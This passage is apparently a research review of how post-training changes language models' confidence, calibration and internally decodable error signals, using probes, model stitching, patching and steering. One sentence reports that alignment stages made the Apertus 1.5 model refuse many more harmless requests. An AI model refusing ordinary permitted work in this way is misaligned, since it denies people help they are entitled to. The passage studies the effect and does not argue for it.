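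Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers leads to overconfidence. They claim that the best possible policy puts all of its probability on a single correct solution, but a policy that spreads its probability over several correct solutions earns the same maximum reward. The proof therefore shows only that the reward doesn't discourage collapse onto one solution, not that it requires collapse.

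Their claim about internal representations has even less support. A classifier trained to detect errors after GRPO had a low AUROC, and they infer that RLVR distorted the model's internal representation. But the classifier used only statistics of the output tokens, not the hidden states. A probe on the hidden states might have worked as well after GRPO as before it.

### Training that repairs confidence

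Ma and colleagues then trained the model's answers and its stated confidence separately. The model writes its solution and then a confidence score. They reward the solution tokens when the answer is correct and the score tokens when the score is close to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with how often the model solved the problem across the whole group of attempts. Neither reward directly affects the other set of tokens. The average calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for the GRPO model's stated confidence, and accuracy was about the same.

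Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used SFT instead. They started from Qwen3-4B, which they say had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. For open questions, confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. For multiple choice, it was the relative probability of the chosen option. The results are averages over seven tasks:

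| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

A simple case shows why the objective matters. Suppose 70% of a certain type of answer is correct, and the model says "Yes" with probability q when asked about one. SFT on the true verdicts minimizes

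−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the calibrated value. If GRPO instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always saying "Yes".

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Both methods did worse than SFT, but compared with the starting model, both lowered the calibration error, GRPO left the AUROC unchanged, and DPO reduced it only slightly. Xie and colleagues also describe SFT as restoring calibration that reinforcement learning had damaged, but they did not measure the model before reinforcement learning.

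The rise in AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 matters more for the internal signal than the drop in calibration error. Rescaling the confidence wouldn't change the ranking within a task, so SFT must have done more than that. It may have taught the model to express information already in its hidden states, or added to that information, since the training data included the questions about whether answers were correct. Xie and colleagues measured only output probabilities, so either is possible.

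### The effect depends on when confidence is read

A single confidence score can miss much of what training does. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on a stronger model's solutions, one with GRPO, and one with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities at each token. Their confidence score was higher when the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens.

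They tested whether the score, taken before the model began reasoning, predicted which problems the model would solve. They also tested whether the score, taken after the model had finished reasoning, helped to choose among many complete solutions by a majority vote among only the 10% with the highest confidence.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote, all solutions | Majority vote, most confident 10% |
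|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with GRPO had the most useful confidence after reasoning and apparently the least useful before it, with an average AUROC of 0.320. But its confidence before reasoning was still informative, because it was higher on the problems the model went on to fail. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than any other number in the pre-reasoning column. On the largest of the four test sets, with 500 problems, the reversed score would give 0.745. The other sets have only a few dozen problems each, so the average is rough, but the pattern suggests that training changed the readout without removing the information. A detector that assumes high confidence predicts success would fail here.

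The distilled model showed a similar reversal later in its solutions. Confidence was higher in correct solutions at first, but higher in incorrect ones toward the end. A researcher who measured confidence only at the end would conclude that distillation had ruined the signal.

Li and colleagues call their measure internal confidence, but they computed it from token probabilities and didn't probe the hidden states. A probe fixed at one position could have the same problem, though, as Yeom and colleagues showed by comparing base and instruction-tuned models.

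### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, connect the two kinds of measurement. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and fitted a linear probe to the hidden state just before the answer begins. The probe learned from 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers then applied it to three other sets of factual questions. For Qwen3-14B, the calibration errors were:

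| Questions | Model's accuracy | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe had the advantage of labeled examples, and low calibration error alone doesn't show that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, even a detector that gave every answer the same 6.6% chance of being right would have no calibration error. But the probe also ranked answers better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions. So a readable reliability signal exists in a reasoning model whose stated confidence is badly wrong. A probe on the finished model can't show whether that signal was stronger or weaker before the model learned to reason.

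The signal depends mostly on the question rather than on the particular answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.650. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was therefore about as accurate as a majority vote.

Xi and colleagues then used the probe to write training data. They proceeded as follows:

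1. The reasoning model generated 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question, each with a stated confidence.
2. The probe scored every response.
3. The researchers replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, including any numbers inside the chain of thought, and left the answer alone. In one response that wrongly named York as the first European City of Culture in the UK, 85 became 66.
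4. Another model checked that the wording still fitted the new number, so that "definitely true" didn't appear next to a confidence of 35.
5. They fine-tuned the base checkpoint from the same family on the responses that passed.

On questions from outside TriviaQA, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.542 for the original reasoning model and 0.113 for the new model, which was trained from the base checkpoint rather than from the reasoning model. When the researchers fine-tuned the base checkpoint without replacing the confidence numbers, it came out nearly as miscalibrated as the original reasoning model, so most of the improvement comes from replacing the numbers. Labeling every response with the average probe score for its question reduced the error slightly further, to 0.099, which is consistent with a signal that mostly reflects what the model knows.

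Stated confidence improved, which could have happened in two ways. The base checkpoint may already have contained the signal, and fine-tuning taught the model to report it. Or the model may have learned from the new labels which kinds of question deserve low confidence, and its hidden states changed in the process. Refitting and transfer tests on the two checkpoints could help distinguish these explanations.

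## Testing whether the model's answers use the signal

Calibration results gave an early hint that post-training can change how a model's answers use the signal while leaving the signal itself in place. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as showing that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while post-trained models are overconfident. They found the same contrast when Llama, Qwen and OLMo models answered trivia questions in their own words.

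### Recovering the base model's confidence

BaseCal uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. In the simpler version, the base model takes the post-trained model's answer as input, and the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens becomes the new confidence. If the post-trained model answers "New Haven" with high confidence, the base model may give those tokens a much lower probability.

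The cheaper version avoids running the whole base model on each new answer:

1. Both models read the same questions and the post-trained model's answers, and the researchers save each model's final-layer hidden states.
2. They fit a linear map, Wh + b, that turns each of the post-trained model's hidden states into the base model's hidden state for the same text. This takes up to 10,000 questions and no correctness labels.
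3. For a new answer, they apply the map and pass the result through the base model's output layer, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities.
4. The average probability of the answer's tokens is the confidence.

The table shows the calibration error on TriviaQA after each post-training stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

| Source of confidence | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
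| Model's own token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Hidden states mapped to the base model | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The token probabilities become less well calibrated at each stage, but stated confidence and agreement between samples become better calibrated, so whether later training harms calibration depends on the measure of confidence. The base model isn't always a good reference. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, the final OLMo 2 model's error fell from 0.440 to 0.271 with the map and to 0.230 with the base model itself, but 0.230 is still high.

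Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely destroy calibration information and that a linear map can recover it. The map's only input is the post-trained model's hidden states, so those states must contain enough information to approximate the base model's confidence. The map worked about as well on sets of questions it hadn't been fitted to. Temperature scaling, which uses labeled answers to rescale the model's own probabilities, did much worse on new sets.

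The paper doesn't report AUROC, but it reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If two measures of confidence have about the same calibration error on the same answers, the one with the lower Brier score generally separates right answers from wrong ones better.

For Llama on MMLU, the map and temperature scaling had almost the same calibration error (0.034 and 0.031), but the map had a much lower Brier score (0.150 against 0.202), so it seems to recover information that the model's own confidence doesn't reflect. On TriviaQA, temperature scaling had the lower Brier score (0.170 against 0.185), so the model's own confidence probably ranked answers at least as well as the map did and mainly needed rescaling.

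It is also unclear how far post-training moved the hidden states. Passing them through the base model's output layer without the map would show whether the map was necessary, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

### How stitching and patching work

BaseCal leaves the post-trained model's answers unchanged, so it can't show what those answers depend on. To find out, a researcher has to change part of the computation and see whether the answer changes. Two methods do this by swapping parts between checkpoints. They can work without converting the parts because the checkpoints share an architecture and descend from the same pretrained weights.

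Model stitching combines layers from two models. A researcher might take the first 8 layers from the base model and the remaining 24 from the post-trained model, then run a prompt through the hybrid. If the hybrid answers like the base model, swapping the early layers is enough to produce the difference between the two models' answers.

Activation patching exchanges hidden states at chosen positions in the prompt:

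1. Run one checkpoint, the donor, on the prompt and save its hidden states after a chosen layer.
2. Run the other checkpoint, the recipient, on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Replace the recipient's hidden states at some positions, such as the tokens of a statement, with the donor's.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish the computation, and record the answer.

The share of the difference that a patch transfers is

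(patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score).

If the recipient scores 0.34, the donor 3.09 and the patched recipient 2.59, the patch transferred 82% of the difference. Patching every position at one layer is equivalent to stitching at that layer, so agreement between the two methods isn't independent confirmation.

### Authorship judgments that got worse

Laubrock used both methods to test whether post-training changes what a model represents or how its answers use it. The first task was to judge whether a German chat message, newspaper segment or textbook summary was written by a human or an AI. Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Authorship is a property of the text, not an error by the model, so the results bear on the reliability signal only by analogy.

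Laubrock measured performance with d′, which is 0 at chance, and scored the model's answers by subtracting the log-probability of "human" from that of "AI". The probes' median d′ was 1.35 on chats (AUROC 0.83), 2.66 on newspaper segments (0.97) and 3.70 on textbook summaries (above 0.99). Classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well, so the information was easy to find in the text itself.

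The models' answers mostly did not use the signal. Many scores were near zero, and some were well below. After post-training, Qwen3 scored −1.01 on newspaper segments, an AUROC of 0.24. A general preference for answering "human" can't explain this, because it wouldn't change the ranking of the segments.

With identical prompts, post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type. The average change across model families was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. Near chance, that equals a drop of about 0.1 in AUROC. The decline holds on average, but only 8 of the 18 combinations got worse with all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the two model families used to trace the change to a training stage, the drop on textbook summaries occurred during SFT, and later stages added almost nothing to it.

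Probes on the tokens of the text transferred between base and final models with little loss, although many were at ceiling, so a small change wouldn't have shown. At the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, transfer lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. Refitted probes at that position also did worse after post-training in four of the six families on at least one type of text, so post-training changed more than the readout in some models. A detector that uses a late layer just before the answer may need refitting even when one that uses the text tokens doesn't.

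The results for Apertus on textbook summaries show where the change sat:

| Model | d′ of answers |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 |
| After SFT | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from base, other 24 from SFT | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers from SFT, other 24 from base | −0.50 |
| Base, with SFT states for the text (layer 16) | 0.43 |
| Base, with SFT states after the text (layer 16) | −0.42 |
| SFT, with base states for the text (layer 16) | −0.11 |
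| SFT, with base states after the text (layer 16) | 0.41 |

The hybrid behaved like whichever checkpoint supplied its early layers, so the change wasn't confined to the final steps that produce the answer. By layer 16, the difference was in the hidden states for the question and answer cue that follow the text. Below layer 14, the hidden states for the text carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

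The hybrids give only a rough location, since some scored higher or lower than both of the models they were stitched from. Those original models scored close to chance on this task, and near chance even a small disturbance can reorder the texts. On a control task where scores were far from chance, stitching caused almost no such overshoot.

### Negated statements that got better

Laubrock's second task was to judge whether statements from public data were true. Some statements contained "not", as in "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and others covered diverse facts without negation. The table gives d′ before and after post-training, with a maximum of 4.54.

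| Model | Negated: probe | Negated: answers | Diverse facts: probe | Diverse facts: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.10 | 2.15 → 2.05 | 1.79 → 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 | 1.95 → 2.09 | 1.41 → 1.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 → 4.34 | 0.06 → 3.46 | 1.82 → 1.93 | 0.81 → 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 1.97 → 4.54 | 2.24 → 2.26 | 1.64 → 1.97 |
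| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 | 2.28 → 2.15 | 1.94 → 1.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.80 | 1.89 → 1.64 | 1.61 → 1.34 |

In four models, answers to negated statements improved a lot after post-training, although probes could already decode the truth almost perfectly before it. This is the clearest evidence that post-training can improve how well a model's answers use the information without making it easier to decode. However, the Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on "True" and "False", so their starting scores are uncertain.

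But a refitted probe can score perfectly even when the signal's geometry has changed. Laubrock also trained probes on plain statements and applied them to negated ones. On the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, these probes ranked the negated statements backward, as though "not" were missing. After SFT, they ranked them correctly. The general truth direction therefore worked for negated statements only after SFT, even though new probes for those statements were perfect both before and after.

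Patching also showed a change in the representation itself. In OLMo 2, moving only the statement's hidden states from the SFT model to the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could use the new states correctly. This also worked when the statement came before the question, so SFT must have changed how the model encodes a negated statement even before it reads the task. In the other three models, the statement's states transferred at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model. In all four models, the states after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network upward.

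OLMo 3 is an exception to the general pattern. Its base model already judged negated statements perfectly, and post-training made it slightly worse at this. d′ dropped from 4.54 to 3.80, a difference of less than 0.01 in AUROC. The decline on diverse facts matters more because the probe's AUROC fell from about 0.91 to 0.88 while that of the answers fell from about 0.87 to 0.83. The answers could have become less accurate because the model had less decodable information, without any change in how it used that information. Both AUROCs also fell in Qwen3, but by less.

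### Two thousand labels that changed the answers

The training data may explain why post-training helped with one judgment and harmed the other. Laubrock searched the SFT data for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Such a search can miss unusual wording, and a correlation across two tasks is weak evidence, so Laubrock also ran an experiment.

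Each run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs added 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles, with either correct or random labels. The table shows the d′ of the answers.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
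| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels for news greatly improved the model's answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but made them worse than chance on chats. A refitted probe could still recover the information about chats, scoring 1.32 after this training compared with 1.42 on the base model.

Fine-tuning seems to have connected the answers to a signal for AI-written news that the base model already represented, even where that signal was misleading. A news probe fitted to the base model ranked the chats backward, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 when the labels were random. Text classifiers trained on the same news also ranked the chats backward, but they matched the answers of the model trained on correct labels less closely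 than the probe did.

Confidence training could have a similar problem if teaching a model to judge its own trivia answers connects its confidence to a signal that fails on mathematics. This experiment doesn't test that. It also doesn't explain why the official SFT made authorship judgments worse, because the run without added judgments didn't reproduce the decline.

### Does the error signal affect the answer?

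Stitching and patching replace whole hidden states, so they can't show that the answer depends on the particular direction a probe finds. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's written reasoning on a mathematics problem would reach the wrong answer. Held-out AUROC reached 0.956 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and was between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. The researchers then tried four ways of using the signal to improve accuracy, and concluded that it is "diagnostic, not causal".

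Two of the four attempts don't test whether the signal affects the answer. One used the probe to choose among several complete solutions, which measures how well the probe ranks them. The probe's choices did worse than a majority vote in nearly every case. In the other, the model revised solutions that the probe had flagged. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point even when the researchers used the reference answers to decide which solutions to revise, so the limit was the model's ability to correct itself.

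The steering test is more relevant. During generation, Yuan and colleagues replaced each hidden state h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's error direction, scaled to length 1. With α = 1, this removes the component along that direction completely. Accuracy changed by only 1 or 2 points in the two models tested, which suggests that this component had little effect on whether they reached the right answer.

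Higher values of α are harder to interpret. With α = 8, a component of 2 becomes −14 and a component of −2 becomes 14. If right and wrong solutions have components with opposite signs, the formula pushes the wrong ones toward "correct" and the right ones toward "error". Adding the same vector to every hidden state would be a better test. Cho and colleagues did this on TruthfulQA and changed the error rate by 9 points, although their grading was unreliable.

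In the patching test, Yuan and colleagues blended hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to zero. This mostly shows that the blend disrupted the model, because a whole hidden state also carries information about the words being written. A narrower test in the same experiment subtracted only the error direction and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. These percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, in which case the gain is two problems and could easily be chance.

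### The angle between detection and control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared a direction for detecting invented entities with one for making a model refuse to answer. The questions included "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe on a small Gemma model separated real entities from invented ones perfectly, yet the model made up an answer for about 70% of the invented ones. Across four models, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with angles of 78 to 83 degrees between them.

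Galeone and colleagues built both directions in this comparison from output-layer weights, without using a probe. For each direction, they averaged the weights for one set of words and subtracted the average for another. The detection direction used cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus confident ones such as "Paris", and the refusal direction used words such as "cannot" minus words such as "Yes".

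The word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the weights for different words were unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11, or an angle of about 84 degrees. The consistency across models may therefore be weak evidence of how they represent uncertainty. A detection direction calculated from hidden states had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, which is also near zero, but this comparison covers only one model.

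Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detection and control directions doesn't predict whether steering will work. Two detection directions that each separated real from invented entities almost perfectly were nearly perpendicular, so there is no single detection direction to compare with the control direction. Llama's angle was similar to Gemma's, but Llama refused every question about an invented entity.

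The angle was also the same in Gemma's base and instruction-tuned versions, which the paper takes as evidence that pretraining sets the geometry. But the matching angle only shows that the output weights for these words barely changed. The hidden states did change, because along the same detection direction, real entities looked more uncertain than invented ones in the base model and less uncertain after instruction tuning.

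### Why failed steering doesn't prove the signal is unused

A direction can fail to steer a model that does use the signal, for several reasons:

- The model may have more than one copy of the signal. If it expresses doubt whenever either of two copies is high, removing one changes nothing while the other remains high.
- The probe may find a different direction from the one the model uses. Many directions can detect the same thing, as the made-up entities show.
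- The intervention may come too late. In Laubrock's study, replacing the text's hidden states at layer 16 had almost no effect, even though the answer depended on the text. Later positions had already taken up the information.
- The researcher may be measuring the wrong outcome. Knowing that New Haven is wrong doesn't supply Hartford. An error signal could make the model less confident without making it more accurate, and Yuan and colleagues' interventions measured accuracy.

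If steering a model along the truth direction doesn't change its answers, a positive control can show whether the steering method works. Laubrock's positive control was to steer models along the direction in which their own answers varied, which should change the answers if steering works. In two base models, the truth direction had no clear effect, but the positive control didn't have a clearly stronger effect than every comparison direction either. The failed steering is therefore only weak evidence about whether those models use the truth signal.

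Successful steering doesn't prove that the model's answers normally use the signal. Laubrock cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an intervention can change the output through a pathway other than the intended one. Steering evidence is more convincing if the effect is larger than that of comparable random directions, and if replacing the component with one from another real example, instead of setting it to an extreme value, has the same effect.

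### When models begin to report changes in their hidden states

A model could also use its hidden states to answer a direct question about them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this by adding a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the hidden states and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The researchers compared how often it said yes with an injection and without one. These are results for OLMo-3.1-32B, in percentage points:

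| Training | Yes with injection minus yes without |
|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| SFT checkpoint, more SFT on preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT checkpoint, DPO with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |

The base model also failed to tell the two cases apart. The model first said yes more often with an injection than without one after DPO, and training on preferred responses alone didn't have this effect. Learning from the contrast between better and worse responses therefore seems to matter. The ability was still weak, since the DPO checkpoint both detected the injection and named the concept in only 3.5% of trials.

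A change in the model's default answer could explain part of the reversal. Suppose an injection disrupts a third of the replies, and the model says yes in 30% of those. If it normally says yes 60% of the time, the injection lowers the overall rate by 10 points. If it normally never says yes, the same disruption raises the rate by 10 points. DPO did lower the rate of false reports to nearly zero, as in the second case. Other evidence suggests that disruption isn't the full explanation, because the researchers traced detection in a Gemma model to a specific mechanism that was absent from the base model.

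Post-training can also suppress these reports. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma, correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports from zero to 7.3%. The instruction-tuned model could evidently detect many injections that it didn't normally report.

An injected concept is an artificial disturbance, so these results don't show when a model becomes able to report its own wrong answers. The stages also differ from those in Laubrock's study, where most of the change in authorship and truth judgments came during SFT. A model may therefore learn to use different kinds of internal information at different stages of post-training.

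## Designing a test across many models

Most of the evidence on post-training comes from a few model families, and the results sometimes differ between models. For example, SFT greatly improved OLMo 2's judgments of negated statements, while the OLMo 3 base model already judged them perfectly. A researcher has to vary the base model, the post-training recipe and the kind of error separately to find out what holds for language models in general.

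### What a comparison of families can show

Besides the Pythia suite, Carmichael compared 17 models from six families on controlled correlation, which measures how well a probe predicts token loss beyond what the model's confidence predicts. At 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 scores 0.263 and Llama 3.2 scores 0.091. Across seven probes fitted to each model from different random starting points, the lowest Qwen score was 0.225 and the highest Llama score was 0.102. The random starting points therefore don't explain the gap, but the two models differ in both architecture and training, and either could explain it.

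Mistral 7B (0.313) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.093) are a closer match because they have the same basic shape. Their scores still differ widely, so shape alone doesn't determine the signal. The training recipe is the most likely reason, although the models may also differ in finer architectural details.

Knowing a model's family isn't enough to predict its score either. Llama 3.2 1B scores 0.286, three times the 3B model's score. The two models differ in shape and, as Carmichael notes, in how Meta distilled them.

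A test across models needs several targets, including each model's own wrong answers, because the choice of target matters as much as the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B's internal signals predict token loss poorly but distinguish simple true statements from false ones very well, so testing only one of these targets would give a misleading picture of how easy the model is to monitor.

Carmichael also compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which makes a useful pilot for a larger test:

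| Model | Change | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | +0.097 | 0.215 | 0.312 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.035 | 0.255 | 0.291 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.026 | 0.313 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.023 | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.002 | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.001 | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −0.009 | 0.275 | 0.266 |

Carmichael concludes that instruction tuning preserves the signal, because the changes are small compared with the differences between families. This is a weak standard, since the smallest Qwen model's score rose by almost half. Some of that gain may come from the probe, since the base model's score rose to 0.248 when the probe had more training tokens. The change in the 14B model is also hard to interpret, because four of the seven probes on its base version scored near 0.185 and the other three near 0.251.

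The pilot also can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the post-training recipe, because each developer applied its own recipe to its own base model.

### One base model, several recipes

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 has three lines of post-training. Think trains the model to reason step by step, Instruct trains it to answer directly, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of the model's checkpoints to find out when its answers become less varied. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

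| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The result shows why a test needs more than one line of post-training, although variety isn't itself a reliability signal. Think and Instruct end up with about the same variety, but DPO has little effect on it in Think and a large effect in Instruct. A study of Think alone would attribute nearly all of the loss to SFT.

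The two lines aren't independent, however. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model after its SFT stage, whereas Laubrock describes both lines as starting from the base model. If Karouzos and colleagues are right, Instruct's SFT started from a model with 38% of the variety left and raised that to 62%, rather than removing 38% of the variety.

The same problem would affect a study of the reliability signal. If Think's SFT rotates the direction, Instruct inherits the rotation, so finding it in both lines counts as only one observation. Comparing Instruct's SFT checkpoint with Think's, as well as with the base model, would show what Instruct's own training added.

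RL-Zero starts from the base model and comes in versions trained on mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mixture. Researchers could use these versions to test whether rewarding correct answers acts directly on the signal for those answers. They would fit correctness probes for mathematics and for code on both the mathematics and the code version. If the reward acts directly on the signal, each subject's signal should change more in the version trained on that subject. If both signals change equally in both versions, a general effect of training is more likely.

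The RL-Zero models' errors are also easier to match with the base model's because their accuracy is similar. On GSM8K, the base model solves 56% of problems in a single attempt, the RL-Zero models 49–61%, and Think 93%. Out of 1,000 problems, the base model would make about 440 errors and Think only about 70, so a comparison with Think depends much more on fixed statements or replayed answers.

Suppressing Think's reasoning would make its format more like Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues did this by giving the model an empty reasoning section, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%. Suppressing reasoning therefore changes the model's errors as well as its format, so it makes sense to report results both with and without reasoning.

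### One recipe, several base models

Tülu 3 offers a partial version of the opposite design. Its developers applied their recipe to Llama 3.1 8B, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a post-training recipe for the 7B, 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models that builds on the same practices. The OLMo team put more weight on permissively licensed data and extended the reinforcement learning stage, so the recipes aren't identical. The SFT stages are probably the closest match, since Laubrock identifies OLMo 2's SFT data as the Tülu 3 mixture.

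Llama 3.1 8B also has Meta's own Instruct version, so three of the four cells in a two-by-two comparison already exist:

| Base model | Tülu-style recipe | Meta's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 Instruct | Missing |

Only Meta could fill the last cell, but researchers can build a complete table by running training recipes themselves. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a fully open model family, comes with code for both stages of its post-training, SFT followed by alignment to human preferences and a written charter. Others could adapt this code to different base models.

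A smaller training setup may be enough. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 with low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, and ran each condition with three random seeds. Besides the correct and random labels described earlier, one condition used labels that followed a stereotype about formal writing, and another asked an unrelated yes/no question about the same texts. These controls help separate the effect of the labels from the effect of practicing the format.

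The same set of conditions would work for reliability. Several base models would be trained to judge whether an answer is right, with either correct or random labels, or trained on an unrelated question. If the probe improves in most of the models, but only with correct labels, the training signal is probably responsible. Adapters may change hidden states less than full training does, so a null result with adapters would be weaker evidence.

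The test should also include models that go through the training stages in different orders. OLMo 2 and the Think and Instruct lines of OLMo 3 go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning before DPO, followed by a final stage of alignment to the charter. If the signal changes at DPO in both families, DPO is a likely cause. If it changes at whichever stage comes right after SFT, the stage's position may matter more than its method.

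These stages also change the form of the answers. In the 70-billion-parameter *Apertus 1.5* model, reinforcement learning shortened the average chat response from 367 to 253 tokens, and DPO then lengthened it to 495. The alignment stages also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Refusals should have their own category, because otherwise a probe that detects refusals could be mistaken for one that detects errors.

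Model size is another reason to compare each post-trained model with its own base. In Wu and Wei's tests on true and false statements, doubling a model's size cut the probe's error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in Ministral-3. Comparing a 7B model from one family with a 14B model from another would mix the effects of size and family with the effect of post-training.

### Which checkpoints are available

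Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose developers release the final checkpoints, from fully open ones, whose developers also release data from the stages in between. Some open-weight releases, such as Qwen 3 32B, don't include the base model, so outsiders can't measure what post-training changed.

| Family | Released checkpoints | Best use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Pretraining, with repeated runs at five sizes | Variation between training runs | No official post-training |
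| Amber 7B | 360 from pretraining, plus AmberChat and AmberSafe | Following one model from pretraining into fine-tuning | One model size |
| OLMo 2 | Thousands from pretraining; SFT, DPO, RLVR | Similar recipe at several sizes | Recipe differs somewhat from Tülu 3 |
| OLMo 3 | All stages; Think, Instruct and RL-Zero | Several recipes on one base | Think and Instruct are not independent |
| Apertus 1.5 | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment | Different order of stages | One line of post-training |
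| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR on Llama 3.1 8B | Second recipe on a widely studied base | No pretraining checkpoints for Llama |

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 Pythia pretraining runs, bringing the total to ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Fitting Carmichael's probe to all ten runs of one size would show how much the final score varies with the random seed. This matters most for the 410M model, whose low score of 0.105 comes from a single run. The extra runs would not add any new architectures, so ten runs at each of two sizes would still compare only two architectures.

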